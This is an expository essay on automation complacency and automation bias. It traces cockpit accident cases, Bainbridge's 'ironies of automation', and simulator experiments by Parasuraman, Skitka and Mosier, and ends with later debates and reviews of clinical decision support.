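As automation increases, people lose the tasks of choosing and acting before they lose the task of watching. A later ten-level scale by Kaber and Endsley, reproduced in Gawron's *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2019), divides each job into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. The person still does at least some of the monitoring at every level except full automation.

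### Accidents in automated cockpits

By 1980 airliners were automated enough that the problems showed up in accident reports. Earl Wiener (not Norbert Wiener) of the University of Miami and Renwick Curry of NASA collected examples. In *Flight-Deck Automation*, Wiener and Curry (1980) remarked that writers on the subject almost always began by assigning people to monitor automatic devices, then conceded that people are poor monitors. They thought cockpits might already be too automated.

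They were not hostile to automation. Crashes into terrain had fallen dramatically after Congress required an alarm that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. Money was also at stake, as one analysis of a large American airline found that using 3% less fuel could raise its profits by 23%.

In December 1972 an Eastern Airlines L-1011 was approaching Miami on a clear night when a landing-gear light failed to come on. The crew flew level at 2,000 feet on autopilot while they investigated, and the captain and first officer struggled to refit the lamp fitting they had removed. None of the crew noticed that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly spiralling down. An altitude alert chimed, and a radar operator who saw the descent asked an ambiguous question, but the crew still didn't realise they had left their assigned height, and the aircraft hit the ground. They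 had relied on the autopilot without checking it, but they were also busy with the light.

Over-trust does not fully explain other cases. A Nord 262 leaving Los Angeles had a device that sensed a loss of engine power and feathered the propeller, turning its blades to reduce drag. The device was meant to keep the crew from shutting down the wrong engine. A broken hose triggered it on the right-hand engine, which had not lost power, and the crew then shut down the left-hand one. The aircraft came down in the Pacific, and people died.

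A false stall warning went off as a Texas International DC-9 was about to leave the ground at Denver. The plane's airspeed and attitude were normal, but the crew abandoned the take-off and ran off the runway. This was a commission error by the usual definition, yet Wiener and Curry thought the pilots probably had little choice, because taking off in an aircraft that might not fly could have been much worse. Another crew ignored three ground-proximity alerts, crossed the runway threshold 61 knots too fast and ran off the far end. Telling pilots to trust their alarms more might have helped this crew, but not the one at Denver.

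Wiener and Curry also reported that training staff had noticed pilots who relied heavily on automatic equipment becoming worse at flying by hand. One training manager wrote that good first officers grew inactive or complacent after only eight or nine months on the L-1011. His airline had doubled their en-route training time when they moved to the older Boeing 707 to train as captains. Some pilots already switched off the autopilot regularly to stay in practice, a habit that regulators later encouraged. But Wiener and Curry knew of no accident in which investigators had cited lost flying skill as a cause.

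Case histories like these show how things can go wrong, but not how often. They leave out the flights on which the same equipment saved a tired crew from a mistake.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs in which operators had "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why such jobs are so hard to do well. She wrote mainly about process plants, where operators keep quantities such as temperature and pressure within limits. She argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more may depend on its human operator.

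Bainbridge argued that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable will try to remove them, but can automate only the tasks he knows how to specify. The operator keeps the rest, which may be an arbitrary set of tasks that nobody has planned support for. Designers also make errors, which Bainbridge believed could be a major source of trouble in running a plant. She admitted that people with data on this were reluctant to publish them, so her readers could not check the claim.

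She next argued that operators lose skill without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. An experienced operator who has only watched for months becomes more like the beginner. When he takes over, he may set the process swinging and be unable to tell whether the swings come from a fault or from his own corrections. He is also likely to be taking over because something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

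Knowledge of how a plant behaves fades in the same way, and operators gain it only by applying it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants then in use relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. If so, a plant's safety record in its first ten years is a poor guide to its safety over the next twenty.

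Even a skilled operator needs to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge described this knowledge as a set of predictions and decisions the operator has already worked out, and it takes time to build up. Operators of manual plants sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to respond to an alarm at once doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

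Engineers had met a mechanical version of this problem. At MIT in the late 1970s, T. L. Brooks was developing a robot arm that could carry out a stored sequence, such as unscrewing a nut and putting it in a box. If the operator took over partway through, the arm's position no longer matched that of his control handle. Brooks's system therefore had a separate takeover state, in which the arm and handle had to match before work could continue. A plant operator who takes over must similarly match his understanding of the plant to its actual state while the fault gets worse.

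Bainbridge relied on Mackworth's results for her argument about monitoring. She wrote that nobody can keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens, and that it is therefore "humanly impossible" to monitor for unlikely faults. An automatic alarm has to do the monitoring, but then someone must notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. "Impossible" is too strong for Mackworth's results, because detection declined by only about 10%. But his signals came every minute or two on average, and a good control system may run for months between failures, so the real job could well be harder than his test.

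Rest and training cannot remove the last difficulty. A company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person, takes more factors into account and applies more exact criteria. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the company bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is not clear why the operator's judgement should prevail when the two disagree. Norbert Wiener had worried that people would be too slow to correct a machine, and Bainbridge added that they might lack the judgement to do so even if they had time.

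Her argument is weaker where an answer is easier to check than to find. A navigator could not work out the most fuel-efficient route in a few seconds, but could see at once that a proposed route passed through a mountain. Checking is hardest when a wrong decision looks as reasonable as a right one.

Bainbridge did not think operators always trusted automation too much. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be there on the night shift or the operators switched the process to manual. This disuse of automation would at least have kept the operators in practice.

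### Bainbridge's remedies and their limits

Bainbridge's recommendations depended largely on how quickly a failure develops. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should shut itself down. If the process can safely run on for several minutes, the operator may have time to work out what is happening. For somewhat faster failures, operators can learn a response so thoroughly on a realistic simulator that it gives them time to think. When a failure takes only seconds, the response has to be automatic and reliable, whatever it costs. She wrote that if engineers cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

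She also wanted failures to be obvious. An automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so she proposed that the automation monitor for unusual movements as well as dangerous values. The main readings should reach the operator through directly wired displays, which would still work if the computer failed. If a person must check the details of a computer's decisions, the program should make them by methods and at a speed the person can follow. That could mean using a less efficient program and giving up part of the reason for buying the computer.

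To keep up their skills, operators could control the plant by hand for a short time on every shift, or practise on a simulator. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge said training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She found it ironic that companies trained operators to follow procedures and then relied on them to use their intelligence when no procedure applied. The most successful systems might need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice in normal work, but owners who automated to cut labour costs will be reluctant to pay for it.

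One common proposal was to give operators more to detect. Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to do this by making the computer fail more often, because the operators would stop trusting it. A study by Ephrath had shown that distrust can make performance worse. Performance was worse with a computer aid than without it, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

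### The complacency experiment of 1993

Bainbridge supported her arguments with examples, but she had not tested whether dependable automation makes people miss its failures. NASA's system for classifying aviation incidents already had a category for "complacency", but investigators applied it after the event. In 1989 researchers working for the US Federal Aviation Administration looked for the effect in a simulated air traffic control task. They found no evidence that people with a fallible computer aid were worse at detecting the problems it missed than people without one.

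Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments in which 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gave a detailed account of what was very probably the first experiment, with 24 adults aged 19 to 43. Participants did three tasks at once:

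- They used a joystick to keep a moving target in the centre of a window.
- They switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level.
- They supervised an automatic routine that watched four gauges for temperature and pressure.

Sixteen times in every ten-minute block, the pointer on one of the gauges moved away from its normal position. If the routine detected this, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. If the routine missed it, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key before the fault cleared.

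| Condition | Caught by the routine in each block | Left to the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 14 of 16 (87.5%) | 2 |
| Constant, low reliability | 9 of 16 (56.25%) | 7 |
| Variable reliability | 14 and 9 in alternate blocks | 2 and 7 in alternate blocks |

In the constant condition, half the people had a routine with high reliability and half had one with low reliability, so the average reliability was the same as in the variable condition, where the routine's reliability changed over time.

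In the first ten minutes, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the routine's failures they caught. The variable group caught significantly more in every block after that. Its detection rate exceeded 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters turned the routine off. The constant group then improved but did not reach the variable group's level.

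People whose routine consistently missed seven of every 16 malfunctions did not differ significantly from those whose routine consistently missed two. Parasuraman and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, since a less reliable aid gives people more reason to check it and more failures to notice. But the groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

Parasuraman and colleagues found that people whose only task was monitoring the gauges detected failures very efficiently, whether the routine's reliability was constant or variable. Those with three tasks had to divide their attention. The experimenters had predicted that constant reliability would lead people to form a fixed view of the routine early on and stop questioning it. The results fit that explanation, although detection rates alone cannot show what people believed or where they were looking.

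The experiment supported Bainbridge's claim that people do not monitor automation well once it has been running acceptably, but it changed the explanation. She had emphasised how hard it is to watch a display on which almost nothing happens. In the experiment, the automated routine failed between two and seven times every ten minutes, and people with nothing else to do caught nearly every failure. When people also had other work, about 20 minutes of consistent automation was enough to make them miss failures. A rest break, which had restored the performance of Mackworth's observers, would not have helped the crew near Miami, who were occupied with a lamp.

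It is less certain that the participants trusted the routine too much. The experimenters told them to focus on the joystick and fuel tasks because the gauges were automated, but also that the routine was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it. Participants who seldom looked at the gauges may have been following the first instruction, and researchers later disputed at length whether that counts as complacency. But if both groups received the same instructions, the instructions cannot explain why the groups differed.

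The participants' inexperience is probably not the explanation either. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that complacency affects both experts and novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

Varying an aid's reliability is hardly practical, because it makes a good aid worse part of the time. Handing a task back to the person at intervals is closer to what Bainbridge proposed. In another experiment in the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues automated one of the three tasks for ten minutes and then returned it to manual control. Automation improved performance on some of the remaining tasks, though the benefit shrank with practice, and people did no worse when they took the task back. But ten minutes is too short for a skill to fade, so the result is little evidence of how a pilot who has hardly flown by hand for months would perform.

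## The experiments that named automation bias, 1996–2001

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, led a four-year research programme, supported by NASA, that included a group working without automation from the start, which the 1993 complacency experiment had lacked. Her main collaborator was Kathleen Mosier, who worked at NASA's Ames Research Center in California and later at San Francisco State University. The automated aids they studied could give wrong instructions as well as miss faults, whereas the 1993 routine could only miss faults.

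Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, introduced the term automation bias for the errors people make when they use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, such as judging a wine by its price. The definition includes an assumed cause, which is that people relied on the machine's message instead of looking for information themselves. Counting errors in a simulator cannot confirm that cause, and the researchers devoted part of their programme to testing it.

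There was already some evidence from pilots. Aviation Today, a trade publication, described a simulator study in which 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose checklists sensed the aircraft's condition automatically. The study was very probably one that Mosier and two colleagues published in 1992, in which the automatic monitor indicated a problem with one engine and the traditional instruments indicated a problem with the other.

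Skitka explained such results with ideas from research on how people treat one another. People prefer the answer that takes the least mental effort. They also try less hard in a group, for example by clapping less loudly in a crowd than alone. Someone who shares a job with a computer may likewise relax and feel less responsible for the result. People also defer to authority, and many assume that a computer knows more than they do. These explanations were plausible, but the research programme still had to show that people treat a computer as they would a colleague or a boss.

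### Eighty students, with and without an aid

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published their main experiment in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?* Skitka described it in detail in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated trips of 8 minutes 20 seconds on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol of their aircraft on a moving target. They also watched a map and pressed a coloured button whenever the aircraft passed a red or blue marker. Finally, they watched a set of gauges, pressing the matching button when one entered its red zone and a reset button when three did so together.

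Half the students also had an automated aid, which displayed a message with instructions when an event occurred. The other half saw the same map and gauges without the messages. On six of the 100 events, the aid displayed no message although the map or gauges called for a response, so the student could make an omission error. On another six, it displayed an instruction that the map or gauges contradicted, such as one naming the wrong button, so the student could make a commission error.

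The experimenters told the students with the aid that it might miss events or give faulty instructions, but that the map and gauges were always accurate. Anyone who looked at the map and gauges therefore knew the right response.

| Events | Average handled correctly with the aid | Average handled correctly without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 on which the aid was silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
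| 6 on which the aid was wrong | 2.1 | about 6 (implied by the totals) |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without one missed 3% of the same events. Aided students also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of the six, and nearly a quarter followed all of them.

The unaided students probably did better on these events because they had to scan the map and gauges for every event, so the critical ones were no different from the rest. Aided students could wait for a message, and on six occasions no message came. They did not obviously use the attention they saved elsewhere, since the two groups did not differ significantly in joystick performance and rated the work as equally hard.

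The aided students relied heavily on the aid, though on average they underestimated its accuracy. They guessed that it announced 81% of events and that 82% of its instructions were right, when the true figure for both was 94%. Telling them its real accuracy might have made them check less. Those who said that the aid let them hand over responsibility made more errors of both kinds. But they answered the questionnaire afterwards, so those who had relied on the aid may have been describing what they had done.

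Overall the aid helped. It added about 11 correct responses on the events it got right and removed about 6 on the events it got wrong or missed. If each critical error did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the students would have been better off without it.

The 3% miss rate probably makes unaided people look too good. The same students failed to respond correctly to about 18% of the 88 ordinary events. One reason may be that the experimenters counted any button press on a silent event as noticing it, even a press of the wrong button. They scored both groups this way, so the comparison between them is still fair.

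Skitka concluded that automation bias was unique to automated settings and did not come from a general tendency to complacency. The first claim goes too far, because her control group had no adviser at all. A student whose human partner called out 94% of events might also have stopped scanning. An experiment would need a human adviser with the same record to separate trust in machines from reliance on prompts in general. The result also conflicts with the 1989 air traffic control study, which found no such effect.

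### Failing to look, or disbelieving the gauges

Someone who follows a computer's wrong instruction may never have looked at the gauges, or may have looked and trusted the computer more. Skitka tried to separate these explanations by giving 200 students three written exercises. In one, the student was a pilot who heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, but the gauges showed engine 1 as normal and engine 2 as failing. The student chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which varied the stated accuracy of the computer and the gauges (50%, 80% or 90%) and the distance to the nearest airport.

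The students mostly followed whichever source was more accurate and split about evenly when the two were equally accurate, so on average they did not prefer the computer. Because they weighed the gauges sensibly once the readings were in front of them, Skitka inferred that people make commission errors because they fail to check. She found this encouraging, because designers can make gauges more noticeable more easily than they can change what people believe about computers.

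The inference is reasonable but indirect. The students were given the accuracy of each source in writing, and they had no joystick to hold and no time limit. They also differed in ways the average doesn't show, with some leaning towards the computer and others towards the gauges. Recording where people looked in the simulator would have tested the explanation directly, but nobody did this.

The other two exercises showed a different problem. One group of students imagined a luxury car with a possible oil failure, and another imagined a nuclear reactor that might be overheating. In both stories, one source called for action and the other implied that nothing was wrong, and students tended to side with the first. In the reactor story, they followed the computer in about 68% of choices when it recommended a shutdown, but in only about 31% when it reported no fault and the gauges pointed to a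 shutdown.

This preference for acting may have affected the simulator results, because the aid's instructions were nearly always to do something, while the gauge readings often implied that people should do nothing. Some of the 65% may therefore reflect a wish to act when in doubt rather than any special deference to the computer.

### Pilots and the false engine fire

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published a parallel study in 1998 with professional pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the traditional dials. The pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. While preparing the pilots, the experimenters reminded them of five signs of an engine fire besides the automated warning. During the flight, the engine-warning display then showed a false fire warning.

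Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, according to Aviation Today. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. The shutdown is hard to defend as sensible caution because it contradicted what the pilots themselves said was safer. Pilots in the simulator studies also missed some events that the automation had not announced.

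In many accounts of the false fire, pilots "remembered" seeing several of the other signs and gave them as their reason for shutting the engine down, although the simulator had shown none of them. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, called this "phantom memory" and reported that it appeared again in her and her colleagues' 2001 study of two-pilot crews. She thought experience could work against pilots here, because those who know what a fire looks like on the instruments may see what they expect to see.

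The pilots may instead have formed the memory afterwards, when they had to explain a decision they had already made. Researchers cannot distinguish the two explanations with a questionnaire, and each calls for a different remedy. A reminder to check might work on a pilot who never checked, but a pilot who believes he has already checked will probably ignore it. In either case, a crew can honestly report a cross-check that never took place, which is a problem for accident investigators.

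The pilots' near-unanimity is not comparable with the students' 65%, because the students faced six wrong instructions about routine button presses and the pilots faced a warning of one of the most dangerous faults an aircraft can have. The pilot study does show that professional training and knowledge of the correct rule were not enough to prevent the error.

### Accountability, training and a second person

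Research on other biases had found that people often judge more carefully when they expect to justify themselves. Mosier and Skitka therefore tried making people accountable, and later tried warnings, reminders and a second crew member. The main results were:

| Remedy | Tested on | Omission errors | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability that the experimenters imposed | Pilots | No significant change | No significant change |
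| Accountability that people said they felt | Students and pilots | Fewer errors overall, with the two kinds counted together | Fewer errors overall, with the two kinds counted together |
| Instruction that they must verify every message | Students | No significant change | No significant change |
| The word "Verify" on every message | Students | No significant change | No significant change |
| Training about automation bias | Students | No significant change | Fewer |
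| A second crew member | Students | No significant change | No significant change |

In the 1998 study, Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. But when they later grouped the pilots by whether they reported feeling accountable for how they used the automation, those who did had double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. Mosier and colleagues had reported the same link in 1996 for both students and pilots.

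Such a link does not prove that feeling accountable prevents errors. Conscientiousness may lead pilots both to feel accountable and to check their instruments. If so, an airline could not get the same benefit by telling pilots they will have to answer for their decisions. The experiment that came closest to doing this had no measurable effect on pilots. But it tested only one way of imposing accountability, and a pilot in a simulator has much less to answer for than a pilot carrying passengers.

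The experiment on training and crews used 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student handled the joystick and buttons. The other helped watch the display while working through up to 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. A third of the crews were told that they could verify the aid's messages, and another third were told that they must. The remaining third also learned what omission and commission errors were, why people make them and how to avoid them.

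Crews given ordinary instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong messages, compared with 3.31 for crews told they must verify the messages and 2.59 for crews taught about the bias. Skitka reported that the last group did significantly better than both others. Its 1.25-error advantage over the crews with ordinary instructions is convincing, but its 0.72-error advantage over the "must verify" group is less so. Results varied widely within each group, and a rough calculation from her figures suggests that chance could have produced the smaller gap. Even the crews taught about the bias followed 43% of the wrong messages, and they took the test right after the training, whereas a pilot might fly for years between such lessons.

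Training may work better on commission errors because a wrong message appears at a particular moment, when a person can remember to check it. Omission errors occur when no message appears, so avoiding them requires constant scanning. This would not explain why the word "Verify" failed, since it also appeared at the right moment. The students may soon have stopped noticing it because it appeared on every message and nearly all the messages were correct.

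The experiment is weak evidence that training leaves omission errors unchanged. Crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six silent events, and each training group had only 32 crews. If training had halved the number of misses, the experimenters would have had only about an even chance of detecting the effect.

The result for crews is stronger. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who published the experiment in 2000, found that pairs and individuals were equally likely to miss events and to follow wrong messages. If two people had watched independently and each missed 31% of the silent events, both would have missed the same event only about 10% of the time. With 48 crews of each size, the experiment would very probably have detected an improvement that large.

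One explanation is that each student relied on the other as well as on the aid. In earlier research, people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. A simpler explanation is that the multiplication problems took the second student's eyes off the display. Giving that student other work was reasonable, since real co-pilots have it too, but it leaves open how much a second person would help if he only had to watch.

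NASA Ames ran its own crew study with professional pilots, and automation bias persisted there too. Every crew had two people, so the study could not show whether two pilots did better than one. The training and reminder results in the table come from students, who had no cross-checking habits that the instructions could reinforce or conflict with.

### What the simulators left out

The students' aid failed about every five and a half minutes. No airline would accept equipment that unreliable, but an experimenter who waited for realistic failures might need months of simulated flight to record one. The high failure rate probably made the students more alert, as frequent signals do in vigilance tests. If so, pilots might miss more than 41% of the failures of a very reliable system. They would also encounter far fewer failures, so the 41% figure is little help in estimating how many accidents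 to expect.

The experimenters also promised the students that the gauges were always right. Any student who ignored them was clearly wrong, so errors could be counted without argument, but the promise removed the hardest part of the judgement. On a real flight deck a gauge can fail as well as a computer, and a pilot who sees them disagree does not know which to believe. A pilot who follows a warning over a gauge and turns out to be wrong may only be unlucky.

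The students had little at stake beyond course credit, and their training lasted minutes. Professional pilots have far more experience and know the consequences of a mistake, so the false-fire result is stronger evidence than a single event would otherwise be. But the pilots knew they were in an experiment, where a fault is more likely than on an ordinary flight and a wrong shutdown harms nobody.

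Time pressure is another difference. In a 2007 study of diagnosis in automated cockpits by Mosier and four colleagues, pilots took longer and checked more information when it conflicted. When they had to decide quickly, they searched less thoroughly and diagnosed the problem less accurately. Students in the written exercises of the 1990s could take as long as they liked to compare the computer with the gauges, so those exercises probably overstated how well a busy crew would weigh the same evidence.

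## Competing explanations and tested remedies, 1997–2017

By the late 1990s, simulator experiments had shown that people with an automated aid missed its failures and followed its wrong instructions. Researchers agreed much less about why, and the right remedy depends on the cause. Teaching pilots about over-trust may help those who believe an autopilot too readily, but it will do little for those who are too busy to check it.

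Parasuraman and Riley began their theory of misuse and disuse with the operator's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off. Trust, workload and risk can influence that choice, but these factors affect one another, and people differ so much that Parasuraman and Riley thought it hard to predict what an operator would do. Once the automation is running, how well the operator monitors it depends on workload, on how reliable and consistent the automation is, and on how clearly it displays its state. The satellite receiver on the *Royal Majesty*, for example, used only small letters to show that it had switched to dead reckoning.

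A company that responds to an accident by telling its operators to pay more attention may be treating misuse when the fault is abuse, because automation left them with a job that nobody could do well. The theory classifies failures well, but it doesn't specify how a person weighs the many influences it lists.

### Trust that is too high, too low or too coarse

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, tried to explain how trust leads people to rely on machines. They defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. The agent can be a person or a machine. In their model, an operator forms beliefs about a machine from its displays, her own experience and what colleagues tell her. Those beliefs affect how much she trusts the machine, and therefore whether she intends to rely on it. Circumstances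 then affect whether she acts on that intention. For example, a pilot may trust an autopilot but still fly by hand because she has no time to engage it.

People can trust a machine more or less than its abilities warrant. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot too much and did not take over even as it flew them into a crash. In some paper mills, operators had too little trust in automatic controllers and rejected them, losing much of the benefit.

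Trust can also be about right on average but wrong for particular tasks. Suppose an aid diagnoses electrical faults correctly 95% of the time and hydraulic faults 60% of the time, but its user expects 80% for electrical faults and 75% for hydraulic ones. The user will reject too much of its electrical advice and accept too much of its hydraulic advice. Lee and See called this poor resolution, because a large difference in ability produces only a small difference in trust. They used "specificity" to mean how closely trust follows a machine's particular functions, or changes in its ability from one moment to the next.

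They also distinguished three bases for trust: performance (what the machine does), process (how it does it), and purpose (why its designers built it). Trust that rests on only one of these is more fragile. For example, a ship's officer who knows only that a receiver has always been accurate has no reason to expect trouble, but would have a reason to check the cable after learning that the receiver depends on a signal from an antenna.

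Lee and See plotted trust against ability and marked good calibration as a diagonal line. Their model is hard to apply because researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and ability as a success rate, and a trust score of five out of seven can't be compared directly with an accuracy of 80%. Experimenters can test whether trust rises and falls with ability, but they need a further assumption to decide when trust is too high.

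### Whether a missed failure proves complacency

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise machines, raised a more basic objection. A person monitoring several instruments can't look at all of them at once, so even an optimal observer will miss some signals. Moray and Inagaki argued that a missed failure is evidence of complacency only if the operator looked at the instrument less often than an optimal observer would have. The 1993 complacency experiment had counted missed failures without establishing how often an optimal observer would have looked.

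A simplified calculation with that experiment's figures shows how much this matters. A fault that the automated routine missed lasted ten seconds, so each look at the gauges could reveal any fault that had started in the previous ten seconds. The more reliable routine missed two faults every 600 seconds. With looks at least ten seconds apart, the average number of faults found per look was therefore

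10 × 2 ÷ 600 = 1/30

Checking the more reliable routine is worthwhile only if missing a fault does more than 30 times as much harm as glancing away from the other tasks. For the less reliable routine, which missed seven faults in the same period, the threshold is about 8.6 times. If a missed fault is 20 times as harmful as a glance, an ideal observer should check the less reliable routine every ten seconds and never check the more reliable one. She would then miss every failure of the more reliable routine without being complacent. If a missed fault is 50 times as harmful, she should check both every ten seconds. A real operator also has reason to check occasionally because otherwise she cannot learn that failures have become more common.

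*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* developed a fuller version of this test for a flight simulation with one automated task. In that model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. The researchers applied the model to earlier data and found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored inefficiently but became more efficient over time. They took this improvement as evidence against complacency. That conclusion is open to question, because people who improved may still have checked too little at first. But they may instead have checked too often, which is also inefficient, so inefficiency alone does not show whether they were complacent.

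Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argued in *Human factors and folk models* that the concept of complacency is itself flawed because it replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts. For example, a definition long used for NASA's incident reports described complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, but self-satisfaction is no easier to observe than complacency.

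Dekker and Hollnagel also argued that such explanations cannot be falsified. An investigator infers complacency from a crew's failure to notice a descent, then explains the failure by the complacency, so no evidence could count against the explanation. Dekker and Hollnagel added that people easily stretch the idea to situations it was not meant to cover. They wanted researchers to describe performance and rely less on uncertain inferences about states of mind. For the crew near Miami, that would mean asking who was looking at the altimeter and who was holding the lamp.

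Moray also objected on moral grounds that a word like "complacency" suggests the operator is at fault, when the trouble often lies in the machine. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) later extended the complaint to the whole discipline of human factors, which they said treats human variability as a liability although no system works without it.

In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended three concepts that the critics had called folk models: situation awareness (an operator's grasp of what is happening and will happen next), mental workload and trust. They argued that it makes no sense to ask whether a concept such as workload is falsifiable, because a concept is not a statement of fact. Researchers can falsify predictions that use the concept, such as a prediction that people who report a higher workload will detect fewer faults. They can also measure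 each of the three through behaviour, bodily signs or questionnaires, separately from how well the person performs the task.

This answer works well for trust, because researchers can ask people how much they trust a machine before seeing how much they use it. It works less well for complacency, which was the critics' main example but not one of the three concepts. A 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman had tested the idea with a questionnaire that measured people's general tendency towards complacency. When the automated routine's reliability was constant, high scorers detected 53.4% of its failures and low scorers 18.7%, the opposite of what one would expect. A claim about complacency can therefore turn out to be false, which counts against Dekker and Hollnagel. But the result also suggests that a complacent attitude, at least as this questionnaire measured it, does not explain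 why people miss failures. Lee and See suggested that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do, but they called for further research.

### Attention as the common cause

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey conceded much of Moray and Inagaki's point. To call a person complacent, they required evidence that she had monitored the automation less often than some standard or optimal rate, and that this had affected the system's performance. In their model, complacency and automation bias both result from how a person divides her attention. She gives less attention to the raw data when she has other work, when the machine seldom fails, and when her own habits and attitudes incline her to leave it unchecked. She checks even less if the machine keeps working, and more if she notices it fail.

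On this account, a person can become complacent without deciding to trust the machine. Each skipped check saves effort and usually does no harm, so skipping becomes a habit. This also explains why lectures about vigilance have little effect, since the operator's daily experience contradicts them. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The earlier student experiments support a weaker claim, because training about the bias reduced commission errors without eliminating them.

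The term "complacency" is still useful only as a description of behaviour that researchers can check against a benchmark. If an operator needed four readings and opened two, researchers can establish that without knowing whether she felt satisfied. Calling her complacent does not explain why she opened only two.

A study of breast screening showed that attention is not the whole explanation either. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) examined software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays) for expert clinicians, who read the images and decide whether to recall each woman for further tests. Earlier studies had concluded that on average the software either helped or made no difference. Alberdi and colleagues found that it reduced some readers' errors on some cases and increased other errors. They could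 not attribute these effects to complacency, and wrote that the effects could occur even in readers who said they mistrusted the software.

They proposed several ways in which the software could lead a reader to miss a cancer:

- The reader searches less of the image. She may be relying on the software, but false marks may also have taken up her time, since many readers try to work out why each mark is there.
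- The reader treats the absence of a mark as evidence that a feature is harmless, although the designers intended the marks only to draw attention.
- The reader becomes less cautious about borderline features. Without the software she would have recalled the woman, but now she waits to see whether a mark appears.

A more sensitive program can make the first problem worse. It marks more cancers but usually also more harmless spots, so the reader may have less time to find the cancers the program misses. Telling her to trust the program less would not give her more time. These were proposed mechanisms, and the study did not establish how often each caused an error.

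### Reviews of wrong advice and of higher automation

In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed the evidence, focusing on clinical decision support, software that advises doctors and nurses on matters such as diagnoses and prescriptions. They screened 13,821 papers and included 74. From the studies that could be pooled, they estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice (risk ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). If doctors got 30% of a set of difficult cases wrong without the software, wrong advice on those cases would raise that to about 38%.

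The 26% increase looks small next to the more than tenfold rise in missed events among Skitka's students, but her unaided students hardly ever missed one. Doctors often get hard cases wrong on their own, so bad advice can't multiply their errors as much. The 26% figure also applies only when the advice is wrong. Most of the research in the review found that decision support improved performance overall.

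Goddard and colleagues listed possible remedies, including training users, stressing their accountability, moving the advice elsewhere on the screen, showing how confident the system is, and giving information instead of a recommendation. They based the list on scattered experiments, and experiments on accountability had already produced mixed results with pilots.

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies, six of them in health care, and found that automation bias also occurred when people had a single task, typically a diagnosis that was complicated to verify. This disputed the common view that people over-rely on automation only when they have several things to do. A doctor with one patient and no interruptions may still accept a wrong suggestion because checking it means combining a dozen test results in her head. Giving people fewer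 tasks will not help if the check itself is too hard. The evidence was thin, however, and few of the studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control group without automation.

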